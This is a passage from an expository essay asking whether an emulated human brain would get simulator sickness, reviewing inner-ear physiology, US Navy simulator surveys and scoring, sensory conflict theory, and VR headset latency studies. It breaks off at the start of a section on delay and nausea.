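# Sensory Conflict, Latency and Simulator Sickness in Emulated Minds

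## The question and the facts about balance behind it

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has built one of a human being. An emulated person would need substitutes for the body and world her brain once had, and those substitutes could be faulty. Suppose engineers have scanned a woman's brain and rebuilt it as software. She sits in a simulated room and turns her head to the right. The program that computes her balance signal registers the turn at once, but the program that draws the room runs a tenth of a second late. For that tenth of a second, her balance signal is that of a turning head, while the picture still shows the view from before the turn.

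Mismatches like this in flight simulators and virtual-reality headsets sometimes make people nauseated and disoriented, and some people feel afterwards that the world is unreal. The question is whether the emulated woman would have the same symptoms and, since she has no headset to take off, whether they would persist.

### The emulated brain and its simulated body

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the roadmap that most later work starts from, distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces what a system does, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps the distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style very well, but it contains none of the brain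 processes that produced the diary, and it will probably make up an answer when someone asks about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out. If the diarist once wrote about a rough ferry crossing, the model may well write that boats make it ill. That sentence would be no evidence about balance circuits, and the question of seasickness properly arises only for a model that contains them.

Such models exist, at best, for very small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues found that work on mice and humans was still at the proof-of-concept stage. The largest piece of human brain that anyone had mapped down to its synapses, the junctions between neurons, was about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 percent of the whole. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web summary of their report, even a minimal emulation needs nearly all the neurons, an accurate map of their connections, different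 cell types, and a time resolution fine enough to capture individual nerve impulses.

Later projects have not met that standard for any mammal. A model of the mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku has nearly ten million neurons, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*, but a mouse has about 70 million, and most of the missing ones lie outside the cortex. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon Systems, a start-up that announced a fruit fly brain model in a simulated body, planned to model a mouse brain "within two years". Stanford University's "digital twin" of the human brain will be an AI model trained on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Functional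 MRI, one of the project's two imaging methods, cannot resolve single neurons, so the result would be a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense. One of the people behind the 2025 report, writing in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, expects a human brain running in a virtual body within the next few decades. Until then, any claim about how an emulated human would fare is an inference from people, animals and much simpler models.

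The simulated body is the software that turns the emulation's motor signals into movement and the results of that movement into sensory signals. It can be a simulation in the weaker sense, since it only has to deliver the right signals. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished an "adequate" body, which gives the emulation enough information of the right kind to function and act, from a "convincing" one, which feels nearly or wholly like the original. They applied the same distinction to the simulated world, and thought a convincing world might be necessary only where the long-term mental well-being of emulated humans or other mammals was at stake. They also warned that new emulations might need time and effort to learn to use unfamiliar bodies.

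They judged that the inner ear's balance signals would be relatively simple to simulate and would take very little computing. That seems right for the signals alone. But their design gives each sense its own rendering engine, all drawing on one shared physics model, and the engines can update at different rates. They mention a picture that changes 30 times a second and touch that may need thousands of updates a second. An accurate balance signal can therefore still disagree with a picture that updates slowly.

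### How the inner ear and the eyes work together

Each inner ear has three semicircular canals and two otolith organs, the utricle and the saccule. The canals sense rotation of the head. The otolith organs sense acceleration in a straight line and the direction of gravity.

Fluid fills the canals, and at the base of each one a soft membrane, the cupula, covers sensory hair cells. When the head starts to turn, the fluid lags behind and bends the cupula, which changes the nerve's firing rate. The canals work in pairs across the two sides of the head, so a turn that excites one inhibits its partner. They measure changes in rotation. If the head keeps turning at a constant speed, the cupula drifts back to its resting position and the signal fades, roughly as e^(−t/τ), where t is the time since the turn began and τ is a time constant. *Is Vestibular Self-Motion Perception Controlled by the Velocity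 Storage?* puts τ at between three and seven seconds. With τ at five seconds, about 5 percent of the signal is left after fifteen seconds. A network in the brainstem and cerebellum, the velocity storage mechanism, prolongs the signal somewhat, but a person who rotates steadily in the dark still loses much of the sense of turning.

The emulated brain developed with a rotation signal that fades. If the simulated body had a rotation sensor that never faded, the sensor would be more accurate, but the brain would receive a signal it had learned not to expect. Sandberg and Bostrom's proposal to compute the movement of the inner-ear fluid itself would avoid this problem.

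The canals also drive the vestibulo-ocular reflex, which keeps the image on the retina still by turning the eyes against the movement of the head. When the head turns right, the eyes turn left in their sockets at the same speed. The pathway has only three neurons in sequence, one from the inner ear, one in between, and one to the eye muscle. *Vestibular and Multi-Sensory Influences Upon Self-Motion Perception* gives the delay as 5 to 6 milliseconds, and *Current diagnostic procedures for diagnosing vertigo and dizziness* gives about 7 to 10. The reflex starts without visual input, so it works in complete darkness. It can be retrained, however. Magnifying lenses make the image move further for the same turn of the head, and the eyes of people who wear them gradually come to move faster.

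In the opening case, suppose the woman turns her head at 50 degrees a second and the software draws the room for the position of her head, as a headset does. Within a hundredth of a second, her eyes are moving left at 50 degrees a second. In an ordinary room that would hold the image steady, but here the picture has not started to move yet, so her eyes sweep across it at 50 degrees a second. According to *Ocular Movement Examination in Peripheral Vestibular Disorders*, about 4 degrees a second is enough for the surroundings to seem to move, which doctors call oscillopsia. When the late picture catches up in speed, the sweep stops, but the room is now 5 degrees from where it should be (50 degrees a second times a tenth of a second). When she stops turning, the room keeps sliding for another tenth of a second. The case and the speed are invented, but for any delay, the error is larger the faster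 the head moves.

During an ordinary turn of the head, the signals from the senses match. The semicircular canals signal a rotation, the view shifts by the same amount in the opposite direction, and receptors in the neck muscles register the twist (proprioception, or muscle sense). Because the brain initiated the movement, it also has a prediction to compare with the incoming signals. Sensory conflict is a difference between the signals that arrive and those the brain expects from its own movements and past experience. According to the leading theory of motion sickness, this conflict causes the sickness.

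The comparison begins in the vestibular nuclei, where signals from the inner ear first reach the brainstem. *From Reflexes to Prediction*, a review of the neuroscientist Kathleen Cullen's work, describes how neurons there combine these signals with others about muscles, eye movements and predicted motion. An emulation that included the brainstem would therefore include at least part of the comparing machinery, even if its makers did not understand how it worked. A model of the cortex alone, like the mouse model on Fugaku, lacks these nuclei and could not be used to investigate the question.

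### Four symptoms to keep apart

"Simulator sickness" is a loose name for several complaints, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for another.

Nausea is the unpleasant feeling of needing to vomit, while vomiting is a physical event. *Mechanisms of Nausea and Vomiting* stresses that each can occur without the other, so an emulation could in principle be nauseated without a stomach to empty. It is less clear how much nausea depends on the rest of the body. Hu, Loureiro and Zhang (2025), in *Sensory signals for nausea*, describe it as a protective response to harmful things a person has swallowed, which also appears in many other conditions and often involves the digestive, hormonal and immune systems. Simulating a body without a gut might weaken or change the feeling, but nobody knows whether it would.

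Disorientation is a disturbed sense of where one is in space and which way one is facing. *Neurotology*, the report of a Brazilian forum of specialists, calls this dizziness and reserves the word vertigo for a false or distorted sense of one's own motion. Researchers can measure disorientation separately from unsteadiness, for example with a pointing task. *Spatial Orientation Impairment in Patients With Bilateral Vestibulopathy and Persistent Postural–Perceptual Dizziness* (Oertle, Becker-Bense and colleagues, 2025) reports the use of such a task with 75 patients with chronic dizziness and 32 healthy people. The formal diagnosis of motion sickness does not require nausea. *Postural stability in individuals with and without motion sickness* reproduces the 2021 diagnostic criteria of the Bárány Society, the international society for balance research. Under these criteria, a symptom from any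 one of several categories is enough, and one of those categories is disturbed regulation of body temperature.

Derealization and depersonalization are psychiatric terms. In derealization, the surroundings seem unreal, distant or dreamlike. *A Case Report of Primary Derealization Disorder* adds "foggy" and "lifeless" from the American diagnostic manual. In depersonalization, people feel detached from their own body, thoughts or feelings, as if watching themselves from outside. Both occur briefly in many people, for instance with anxiety or after drug use or a head injury, and doctors diagnose a disorder only when they persist or recur. There is a link with balance, though it looks thin at this point. *Impact of depersonalization on the course of depression* lists vestibular disorder among the rare medical causes.

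Unlike a biological person, an emulated woman who believes that her room is not real is correct, so her belief is not a symptom. *Depersonalization and derealization as sequelae of a temporal lobe lesion* points out that people with derealization can still tell what is real, but the world feels different to them. An emulated woman could know that her room is software and feel at home in it. She would have derealization only if the room felt flat and far away, and asking her whether it is real would not reveal that.

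### The argument in six steps

The worry about emulations is a chain of claims, and different evidence bears on each.

1. The emulation contains the circuits that register sensory conflict. A faithful copy of a whole brain would contain them by definition, but a partial or simplified one might not. Experiments on mice with a blocked brain pathway, and studies of people whose inner ears do not work, help to identify what a model must include before it can become sick.
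2. Its simulated body produces conflict. The nearest thing to a test is the model of a fruit fly's brain in a simulated body, where one can look at how brain, body and world exchange signals and where the timing could slip.
3. Conflict produces the bad state. For nausea and disorientation, the evidence comes from the US Navy's flight simulators and from headsets with a measured delay. For derealization and depersonalization it has to come from elsewhere, from people questioned after virtual reality and from virtual worlds in which impossible things happen.
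4. The conflict lasts. A fault in the software can last for as long as nobody repairs it, but conflict is a difference from what the brain expects, and a brain can learn to expect a constant fault. People who have lived in rotating rooms, worn reversing goggles or spent a week in a headset show how far this learning goes.
5. The state lasts as long as the conflict. This could be wrong in either direction. The symptoms might wear off while some conflict remained, or they might continue after it had gone, as in mal de débarquement, a condition in which people go on feeling the rocking of a boat long after they have left it.
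6. The emulation feels the state.

If the claim about circuits or the claim about the simulated body is false, emulations will not get this kind of sickness. If only the claim that the conflict lasts is false, a new emulation might still have some very bad first days.

No case tests the sixth step, which remains an assumption throughout. Sandberg and Bostrom listed "mind emulation", a copy that has experiences of the same kind as the original, among their levels of success, but set it aside. They noted that it requires that the same mental state can exist in different physical materials. Zanichelli and colleagues leave out consciousness. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, denies that today's virtual fly brains are conscious.

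Sandberg and Bostrom thought that enough apparent success with emulation would be persuasive evidence that minds can run on other materials. For nausea, at least, that is hard to accept without more argument. An emulation copies the causes of behaviour, including the causes of saying "I feel sick". If the original woman would have said it after turning her head in that room, a faithful copy would say it too, whether or not the copy felt anything. Further measurements of nausea in humans will not settle the moral question of what the copy's makers should do while they cannot tell whether it feels sick.

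## Flight simulators of the US Navy: how conflicting signals make people sick

In the mid-1950s the US Navy ordered a helicopter simulator from Bell Aircraft to teach pilots to hover. It showed a moving view of the ground, but the cockpit stood still. Many of the people who tried it at the factory, most of them helicopter pilots, got vertigo, which they blamed on the lack of any felt motion. *Introduction to and Review of Simulator Sickness Research* (Johnson, 2005) reports that after the trainer reached the naval air station at Pensacola, two psychologists, Havron and Butler, questioned 36 people who had used it, and 28 reported some sickness. It usually began within ten minutes and often lasted for hours. One instructor became so disoriented that he later had to stop his car, get out and walk around before he could drive on. According to the Flight Safety Foundation (1991), Havron and Butler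 first used the term "simulator sickness" in 1957 and were the first to do so.

Two other investigators, Miller and Goodson, found that the picture was blurred, showed sizes in the wrong perspective, and shifted near and far objects against each other by the wrong amounts. They tested two possible optical causes on ten enlisted men, found no effect, and concluded that people differ too much in susceptibility for such a small group to give a conclusive result. The sickness was one of the main reasons the Navy gave up the trainer. The episode shows that a simulator can make healthy people ill, but not whether the still cockpit or the faulty picture caused the sickness.

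### What the Navy surveys found

Reports of sickness increased again around 1980, as the Navy bought simulators with wide, detailed, computer-generated views. *Guidelines for Alleviation of Simulator Sickness Symptomatology* (Kennedy, Berbaum and colleagues, 1987) gave the first results of a survey of ten simulators, in which between 12 and 60 percent of users had symptoms, depending on the machine. Later figures from the Navy survey, reported by Johnson, cover 1,186 sessions and count anyone with at least one symptom. The range was 10 to 47 percent for simulated aeroplanes and 26 to 69 percent for simulated helicopters. This count is generous because it could include a pilot who was merely tired at the end of a session.

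Helicopters fly low, and the ground streams past faster and in more detail the closer it is. A wide view that streams past produces vection, the feeling that one is moving. This probably explains much of the difference in sickness between helicopter and aeroplane simulators. Moving the cockpit did not prevent sickness. In *Correlating Visual Scene Elements with Simulator Sickness Incidence*, Kennedy, Berbaum and Smith (1991) found sickness most common in helicopter simulators that moved, but these also had a different kind of display from the aeroplane simulators, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of motion. The 1987 guidelines of Kennedy and colleagues describe one simulator with a misaligned and distorted picture, changes in brightness, and signals that were out of sync. Any of these might have caused the sickness there, but no single fault explained it in all ten simulators.

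The guidelines also reserve the term "simulator sickness" for situations that cause nausea in the simulator but not in the aircraft. The same distinction would apply to an emulation. If the emulated woman were on an accurately simulated ferry in a storm, she might get seasick because the simulation was accurate, and that would not count as simulator sickness.

Most pilots who had symptoms recovered quickly. Johnson reports a study of 742 sessions in 11 Navy and Army simulators, in which 45 percent of the pilots had symptoms when they got out. The symptoms cleared within an hour for 75 percent of those pilots and took one to six hours for 17 percent. They lasted longer for the other 8 percent, or about one in 28 of all sessions. Odder after-effects could appear later. AGARD's *Motion Cues in Flight Simulation and Simulator Induced Sickness* (1988), the proceedings of a NATO symposium, mentions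 six people at a British research simulator who later had spinning sensations, usually when they went to bed. One of them cancelled a flight the next day.

Commanders responded with rules about flying after simulator sessions. At the US Army airfield at Hanau, in Germany, pilots who had used the Cobra helicopter simulator could not fly until the next duty day, and anyone who had to stop a session early because of sickness was grounded until a flight surgeon had seen him. Recommended waits elsewhere ranged from 6 to 12 hours, usually with advice to wait until the next day. These rules were precautions, as Johnson found no documented flying or road accident that anyone had linked to simulator sickness. When he wrote, the Army's main aviation school had no such rule except a one-hour wait after one trainer. Simulator sickness was still a problem in 2018, when Geyer and Biggs published *The Persistent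 Issue of Simulator Sickness in Naval Aviation Training*.

All these pilots recovered outside the simulator, where their senses agreed. The emulated woman could do that only if somebody repaired the fault or moved her to a world where her senses agreed. The pilots' recovery times are some guide to what would happen after that, but not to her condition while the fault continued.

### Scoring the sickness

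The standard measure came from the same Navy data. Kennedy, Lane and colleagues (1993), in *Simulator Sickness Questionnaire*, started with a checklist of 28 motion sickness symptoms that pilots had filled in before and after 1,119 sessions. They dropped 12 symptoms that were too rare, did not change, or were misleading. Vomiting, for example, had occurred only twice in about 1,200 sessions, and boredom was most frequent in the simulators that caused hardly any other complaint. They then used factor analysis, which finds answers that tend to rise and fall together, to sort the other 16 symptoms into three overlapping groups.

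| Subscale | Symptoms | Multiplier | Mean in the Navy sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nausea | general discomfort, increased salivation, sweating, nausea, difficulty concentrating, stomach awareness, burping | 9.54 | 7.7 |
| Oculomotor | general discomfort, fatigue, headache, eyestrain, difficulty focusing, difficulty concentrating, blurred vision | 7.58 | 10.6 |
| Disorientation | difficulty focusing, nausea, fullness of head, blurred vision, dizziness (eyes open), dizziness (eyes closed), vertigo | 13.92 | 6.4 |

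Respondents rate each symptom from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). The scorer adds up the ratings in each group and multiplies each sum by that group's number in the table. For total severity, the scorer adds the three unmultiplied sums and multiplies the result by 3.74. Kennedy and colleagues chose the multipliers only to give every scale a standard deviation of 15 in the Navy sample.

A hypothetical pilot reports moderate eyestrain (2) and slight nausea, stomach awareness, dizziness with her eyes closed and blurred vision (1 each). Nausea and stomach awareness add up to 2, so her nausea score is 2 × 9.54 = 19.1. Eyestrain and blurred vision add up to 3, for an oculomotor score of 3 × 7.58 = 22.7. Nausea, blurred vision and dizziness also add up to 3, for a disorientation score of 3 × 13.92 = 41.8. Her total severity score is (2 + 3 + 3) × 3.74 = 29.9, compared with a Navy mean of 9.8.

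Her highest score is for disorientation, although her worst complaint was eyestrain, so scores on different subscales do not show which symptom bothered her most. They are for comparing her with other people on the same subscale. She stands out in that comparison because at least 40 percent of the Navy answers on every subscale were zero. Kennedy and colleagues also followed 3,691 flights in two helicopter trainers, where scores rose when the schedule increased to two flights a day and included Saturdays, and fell again afterwards. They suggested monitoring the scores to detect when a simulator had drifted out of calibration, and an emulated person's complaints could serve the same purpose.

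The questionnaire would need changes first, however. Salivation, sweating, stomach awareness and burping are four of the seven nausea items, and someone whose simulated body had no glands or gut might score zero on them however ill they felt. None of the 16 items covers the feeling that the world is unreal, so the Navy scores are not evidence about derealization.

### The theory of sensory conflict

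James Reason and J. J. Brand concluded in their 1975 book *Motion Sickness* that motion sickness comes from a mismatch between what people sense and what they have learned to expect. Earlier explanations blamed the motion itself, or a disagreement between the eyes and the inner ear, but neither is quite right. Blind people get seasick at normal rates, as Johnson notes, and so do sighted people in blindfolds. Passengers who have got used to a ship can feel ill again on dry land, where their eyes and inner ears agree.

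Reason worked this out in 1978 as the neural mismatch model. The brain keeps a store of past motor commands together with the sensory signals that followed them. When a person moves, the command calls up the signals that usually follow, and a comparator checks them against the signals that actually arrive. A lasting difference has two effects: it revises the store, and it brings on the symptoms. Charles Oman, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later replaced the store with what control engineers call an observer, a running model of a system that predicts its sensor readings and uses the errors to correct itself. In its simplest form the comparison is

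c(t) = s(t) − ŝ(t)

where s(t) stands for the signals that arrive at time t, ŝ(t) for the signals the brain predicts from its own motor command and from experience, and c(t) for the conflict. Each stands for a list of numbers, with one entry per sense.

The emulated woman from the opening case, whose picture runs a tenth of a second late, turns her head to the right at 50 degrees a second for one second. With rightward motion counted as positive, her brain predicts 50 from the canals and −50 from the view.

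| Moment | Conflict in the canals | Conflict in the view |
|---|---|---|
| First 0.1 s of the turn | 50 − 50 = 0 | 0 − (−50) = 50 |
| Rest of the turn | 50 − 50 = 0 | −50 − (−50) = 0 |
| First 0.1 s after she stops | 0 − 0 = 0 | −50 − 0 = −50 |

One turn therefore produces two short bursts of conflict, in opposite directions, although the balance signal is correct throughout. In the Navy's hover trainer, the error was in the balance signal. When the pilot moved the controls, the view swung as he expected, but his semicircular canals did not signal the turn.

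Two bursts of a tenth of a second make nobody sick. The theory needs a stage at which conflict builds up and slowly drains away, and the simplest version is

dn/dt = |c| − n/τ

where n is the accumulated conflict, |c| is the size of the conflict regardless of direction, and τ sets how slowly the total drains. Each burst adds 5 degrees (50 degrees a second for a tenth of a second), so each turn adds 10. Suppose that τ is ten minutes and that she turns her head ten times a minute. The total then climbs towards 1,000, reaching 39 percent of that after five minutes, 63 percent after ten and 95 percent after thirty. Nausea begins when the total passes a threshold, which differs from person to person. Oman's own version has a fast stage and a slow one, so that people who are already queasy react more strongly to each new conflict. The numbers here are invented, but the gradual rise fits the hover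 trainer, where the sickness usually took a few minutes to start.

It fits the after-effects less well. With these numbers, less than 1 percent of the total would remain an hour after the conflict stopped, but a quarter of the pilots who had symptoms still had them after an hour. Either the total falls far more slowly in some people, or their brains had begun to revise their expectations, so that the ordinary world now conflicted slightly with them.

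Critics also object, more basically, that nobody can measure what a brain expects. Supporters can infer a large conflict whenever someone gets sick and a small one whenever someone does not, so no result could count against the theory. Johnson lists several awkward cases. Some tilted rooms and motionless simulators cause no sickness although the signals seem to disagree, and passengers get sicker than drivers although both undergo the same forces. The equation can explain the passengers, since a driver's own commands improve the prediction and shrink the conflict, but it cannot explain the tilted rooms unless somebody can measure ŝ independently. Researchers have since looked for neurons that compute the difference between expected and actual signals. The makers of an emulation could inspect every neuron's activity, so they could in principle measure the conflict directly if they knew which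 neurons carried it.

Not all conflict has to come from learning. Fred Guedry, who wrote the summary of the symposium in AGARD, accepted the theory with one reservation: signals that call for opposite reactions from the same muscles at the same moment may set off an inborn alarm. If he was right, some faults in a simulated body may remain intolerable regardless of practice.

### Were experienced pilots sicker?

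If learned expectations cause simulator sickness, experienced pilots should be affected more than students. A pilot with thousands of hours knows exactly how a helicopter responds to the controls, while a student has only a vague idea, so the same imperfect simulator should conflict more with the pilot's expectations. Results from the hover trainer seemed to support this, with symptoms in 60 percent of the instructors and only 12 percent of the students. These figures are best treated as rough, because they are hard to reconcile with the overall count of 28 out of 36 unless nearly all the other staff who tried the trainer fell ill.

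Later studies in Johnson's review disagree on whether experienced pilots are more prone to simulator sickness. In a Navy simulator for air combat, 47 percent of aviators with more than 1,500 flight hours had symptoms, compared with 18 percent of those with fewer. Surveys of simulators for the Cobra, Lynx, Blackhawk and Seahawk helicopters also found more sickness among experienced pilots. Studies of the Chinook, Apache, Pave Hawk and Hercules simulators found no such relation. The Pave Hawk study had only 13 pilots, but the Apache study had 127, with between 150 and 8,400 flight hours each, so small samples cannot explain all the studies that found no relation.

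Age complicates the comparison because pilots get older as they accumulate flight hours. Johnson cites correlations of 0.67 and 0.75 between age and flight hours. The Hercules study held age constant and found almost no relation between hours and sickness (a correlation of 0.03). But half of its "novices" had more than 1,465 hours in other aircraft, so it hardly compared experts with beginners. In the Lynx survey of pilots aged 23 to 42, sickness rose with flight hours but not with age, which is the best single piece of evidence for an effect of experience. Together, the studies suggest that flying experience makes sickness worse in some simulators, but not reliably.

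This may matter less for an emulation than it seems. Even the students had spent about twenty years learning how the world moves when they turn their heads. In a tank simulator, 36 percent of the trainees interviewed had felt discomfort although none of them had ever driven a tank, so expectations about a particular vehicle are evidently not necessary for discomfort. The emulated woman would bring a lifetime of expectations about walking, reaching and looking around, and she would test them thousands of times a day. The pilot studies cannot show how much those expectations contribute, because everyone in them was already used to ordinary movement.

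### Other explanations

Sensory conflict theory does not explain why a mismatch should upset the stomach. The psychologist Michel Treisman suggested in 1977 that the mismatch sets off a false alarm about poison. Before there were ships and cars, an animal's senses most likely disagreed because it had eaten something toxic, and vomiting would get rid of it. Motion sickness is widespread among animals and occurs even in fish, which is consistent with an old and general defence. Johnson mentions some experimental support from a 1983 study by Money and Cheung. The hypothesis adds to conflict theory, but it explains nausea much better than it explains eyestrain or headache. Those symptoms are prominent in simulators, where under 1 percent of people vomit. An emulated brain could not be poisoned through a simulated stomach unless somebody programmed the poison, but it would include the alarm along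 with everything else copied from the original. On Treisman's account, the woman should still feel nauseated, even though the nausea would serve no purpose.

In 1991, Gary Riccio and Thomas Stoffregen argued that animals become sick because they have not yet learned to keep their bodies stable in a new situation, rather than because their senses conflict. People standing still sway slightly, at 0.01 to 0.4 cycles a second. Ships, cars and aircraft can rock at 0.08 to 0.4 cycles a second, the range that causes sickness, and according to their theory this rocking interferes with the body's own corrections. In experiments by Stoffregen and his colleagues, people became measurably unsteady before they felt ill. This order favours the theory, though sensory conflict could also disturb balance before it causes nausea.

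Of the 11 studies in Johnson's review that tested balance after simulator sessions, six found unsteadiness and five did not. The five had about half as many participants on average. Lying down relieves motion sickness, as Riccio and Stoffregen would expect, but people who lie down also move their heads less, and head movements make the sickness worse.

Age should help separate the two theories. Balance declines in old age, so if instability causes motion sickness, as Riccio and Stoffregen argue, old people should get sicker. In surveys of travellers, motion sickness becomes very rare after 50, which counts against their theory, although the surveys rely on people's memories of their own travels. But in 22 studies with 469 participants, using a driving simulator that did not move, older drivers were much more susceptible. Defenders of conflict theory can attribute the travellers' resistance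 to long experience of vehicles and the drivers' sickness to fixed expectations of a car, but critics object to a theory loose enough to explain both findings. A cleaner test would be to hold people's heads, bodies and limbs completely still while giving them conflicting sensory signals, since Riccio and Stoffregen predict that nobody would then get sick.

On their theory, the software that moves an emulated person's body puts her at risk. Muscles that respond with the wrong force, or a floor that gives way slightly, could make her sick even if every picture arrived on time, and firmly supporting her simulated body should help at once. Conflict theory predicts that, even with this support, a late picture would make her sick whenever she looked around.

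*Gaze Under Strain*, by Demirseren, Komogortsev and Raju (2026), describes another proposed explanation, that moving images overwork the eyes and the strain brings on the symptoms. Blind people can get seasick, so visual motion cannot be the whole cause, but it might contribute in simulators, where eye complaints are so common. Demirseren and colleagues analysed the eye movements of 19 people who travelled through a virtual environment for up to 20 minutes and rated their discomfort every minute. As discomfort rose, people held their gaze on one spot for shorter times. The link grew stronger as the session went on, but it does not show which caused which.

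Demirseren and Adhanom (2026), in *How Early Can You Tell?*, looked at the first minutes of the same sessions. The change in the scatter of people's gaze over the first two minutes accounted for 45 percent of the variation in how fast their discomfort rose later. Unexpectedly, discomfort rose more slowly after larger increases in scatter. Early changes in gaze also did not distinguish the people who ended up sickest from the rest. With 19 participants, this is weak evidence either way, but it gives the strain theory little support.

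If strain in the eye muscles were the cause, the emulated woman should not get sick when the software turns her eyes on command but sends no signals of effort back from her simulated eye muscles. Under conflict theory, leaving out those signals might make her sicker, because her brain has received them all its life and would expect them.

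## Headsets with a measured delay: how much lag people tolerate

The Navy's simulators had several faults at once, so nobody could tell how much sickness each one caused. A virtual-reality headset tracks the wearer's head and redraws the scene as the head turns. Experimenters can delay the picture by a known number of milliseconds and change nothing else, so they can measure the effect of delay alone. The emulated woman also sees a delayed picture, which makes these experiments the closest human comparison to her case.

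### Where the delay comes from

In *Measuring motion-to-photon latency for sensorimotor experiments with virtual reality systems*, Warburton, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2022) explain where a headset's delay comes from. The headset samples its motion sensors and sends the readings to a computer. The computer works out where the head is, updates the virtual world, draws a picture for each eye and sends the pictures to the screens. The latency is the total time these steps take. In *Perceptual Requirements for Low-Latency Head-Mounted Displays*, Penner, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026) put it at 30 to 60 milliseconds for most commercial headsets and as low as 12 for Apple's Vision Pro.

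Screens add to the delay because they show complete pictures, or frames, at fixed intervals. At 90 frames a second, a frame that isn't ready in time is delayed by another 11 milliseconds. *Novel Approach to Measure Motion-To-Photon and Mouth-To-Ear Latency in Distributed Virtual Reality* (2018) reports that the average delay on an HTC Vive headset was 5 milliseconds at first, 18 when the software delayed every picture by one frame, and 120 when it delayed them by ten. With the one-frame delay, individual readings ranged from 10 to 25 milliseconds.

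Headsets hide much of their delay by predicting head movement. The software estimates how fast the head is turning and draws the scene for where the head should be when the picture appears. This works well in the middle of a steady turn. Warburton and colleagues point out that at the start of a sudden turn, the sensors have recorded no movement to extrapolate from, so the full delay remains. When the turn ends, the software may draw the scene for a position beyond where the head stopped.

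Just before the screen lights up, most headsets also read the sensors again and shift the finished picture to fit the newest head position. The contents of the picture are still old, so a moving ball appears where it was when the computer drew it. These tricks make headsets more comfortable but make their delay harder to state. Other laboratories measured a delay of about 22 milliseconds on the Vive, but the figure for any headset that uses prediction depends on whether the test movement was smooth or sudden.

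### How far off the picture is

The emulated woman's single turn at 50 degrees a second put the room 5 degrees out of place. People in experiments usually swing their heads back and forth, and for that movement there is a simple formula. Suppose the head swings by an angle A to either side, f times a second. Its direction at time t is

θ(t) = A sin(2πft)

With a delay d and no prediction, the picture shows the view for the direction the head had at time t − d. The error is the difference between the two directions:

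e(t) = A sin(2πft) − A sin(2πf(t − d)) = 2A sin(πfd) · cos(2πf(t − d/2))

The cosine never exceeds 1, so the largest error is 2A sin(πfd). It occurs near the middle of the swing, where the head moves fastest. The room's false movement peaks at a speed of 2πf times that error. The table gives the results for a swing of 15 degrees to either side.

| Delay | Largest error, one swing in two seconds (0.5 Hz) | Top speed of the false movement at 0.5 Hz | Largest error, one swing a second (1 Hz) |
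|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 0.1° | 0.3° per second | 0.2° |
| 20 ms | 0.9° | 3.0° per second | 1.9° |
| 50 ms | 2.4° | 7.4° per second | 4.7° |
| 100 ms | 4.7° | 14.7° per second | 9.3° |
| 200 ms | 9.3° | 29.1° per second | 17.6° |

Doubling the speed of the head changes the error about as much as doubling the delay. A limit in milliseconds therefore means little unless the head movements are also specified. Someone who keeps her head still can tolerate a very long delay.

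Predicting head movement reduces this error. If the software assumes that the head will keep its last measured speed, the largest error at 50 milliseconds and 0.5 Hz falls from 2.4 degrees to about 0.2 by the same formula. The remaining error is greatest where the head slows down and turns back. Real head movements start and stop less smoothly than a sine wave, so prediction will help less in practice.

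### Delay that people notice

If people begin to see their surroundings move when the motion reaches about 4 degrees a second, the figure given earlier for oscillopsia, those making the slower swing in the table should begin to notice a delay at about 27 milliseconds. Penner and colleagues measured a threshold close to that. Thirty people bit on a bar that held their heads to a rotating mount, and turned back and forth in front of a large television. The software predicted far enough ahead to cancel the system's own delay of 26 milliseconds. In each trial, people saw the scene once without delay and once with it, and said which looked steadier. The threshold was the delay at which they chose the scene without delay three times out of four.

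In a wholly virtual city, the average threshold was 33.6 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 17.1. This average excludes five of the 30 people, who could not reliably detect even a 60-millisecond delay, so the true average for the group must be higher.

The same people were far more sensitive when virtual balls floated above real posts. Their average threshold was 2.8 milliseconds, because even a very small delay made the balls slide against the stationary posts. An emulated person sees no real objects, so if one program draws her whole view, the figure for the virtual city is the better guide. But if separate programs drew her hands and the room, and one lagged behind the other, she might notice a difference of a few milliseconds.

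Earlier estimates differ widely. Penner and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment that measured a threshold between 5 and 25 milliseconds, and a 2001 experiment in which people noticed the scene swimming only after the experimenters added 180 to 320 milliseconds of delay. The headset in the 2001 experiment already had a delay of 120 milliseconds, and its users answered yes or no instead of comparing two scenes. Both features tend to make people look less sensitive than they are.

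### Delay that spoils what people do

Penner and colleagues built a headset to test shorter delays in ordinary tasks. It shows its wearer live video of the real room only 2 milliseconds late. Mirrors give the cameras the view from the wearer's eyes, and the computer passes on each row of the picture as it arrives instead of waiting for a whole frame. In a first study, 27 people caught balls from a machine, traced mazes on paper and released a button when a light came on, with delays of 2, 14.3 and 29 milliseconds. They caught fewer balls at 29 milliseconds than at either shorter delay, and they crossed maze walls more often at 29 milliseconds than at 2.

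Their reactions to the light also slowed, but the video delayed the light itself, so even someone with unchanged reflexes would have let go later. The catching and maze results are better evidence.

A second study, with the 30 people who also took the threshold test, added a delay of 23 milliseconds. People clearly preferred delays of 2 and 14.3 milliseconds to 23 and 29, and had no preference within either pair. They still caught the most balls at 2 milliseconds, so a delay can evidently hurt performance even when people don't mind it. Those who were best at detecting delay in the threshold test did not rate the longer delays as worse.

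Warburton and colleagues cite similar limits from older work. A delay of 17 milliseconds reduced the time people could keep a pointer on a moving target, and 40 milliseconds made handwriting and tracing slower, less accurate and less neat. The emulated woman's delay is 100 milliseconds of emulated time, the time that passes inside the emulation, which is much longer than any of these. She would probably be clumsy with a pen or a ball even if she didn't feel ill.

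### Delay that makes people sick

Penner and colleagues did not ask their volunteers about nausea, so their study does not show how much lag people can tolerate before they feel sick. The evidence on sickness comes from experiments with longer delays, and their results conflict.

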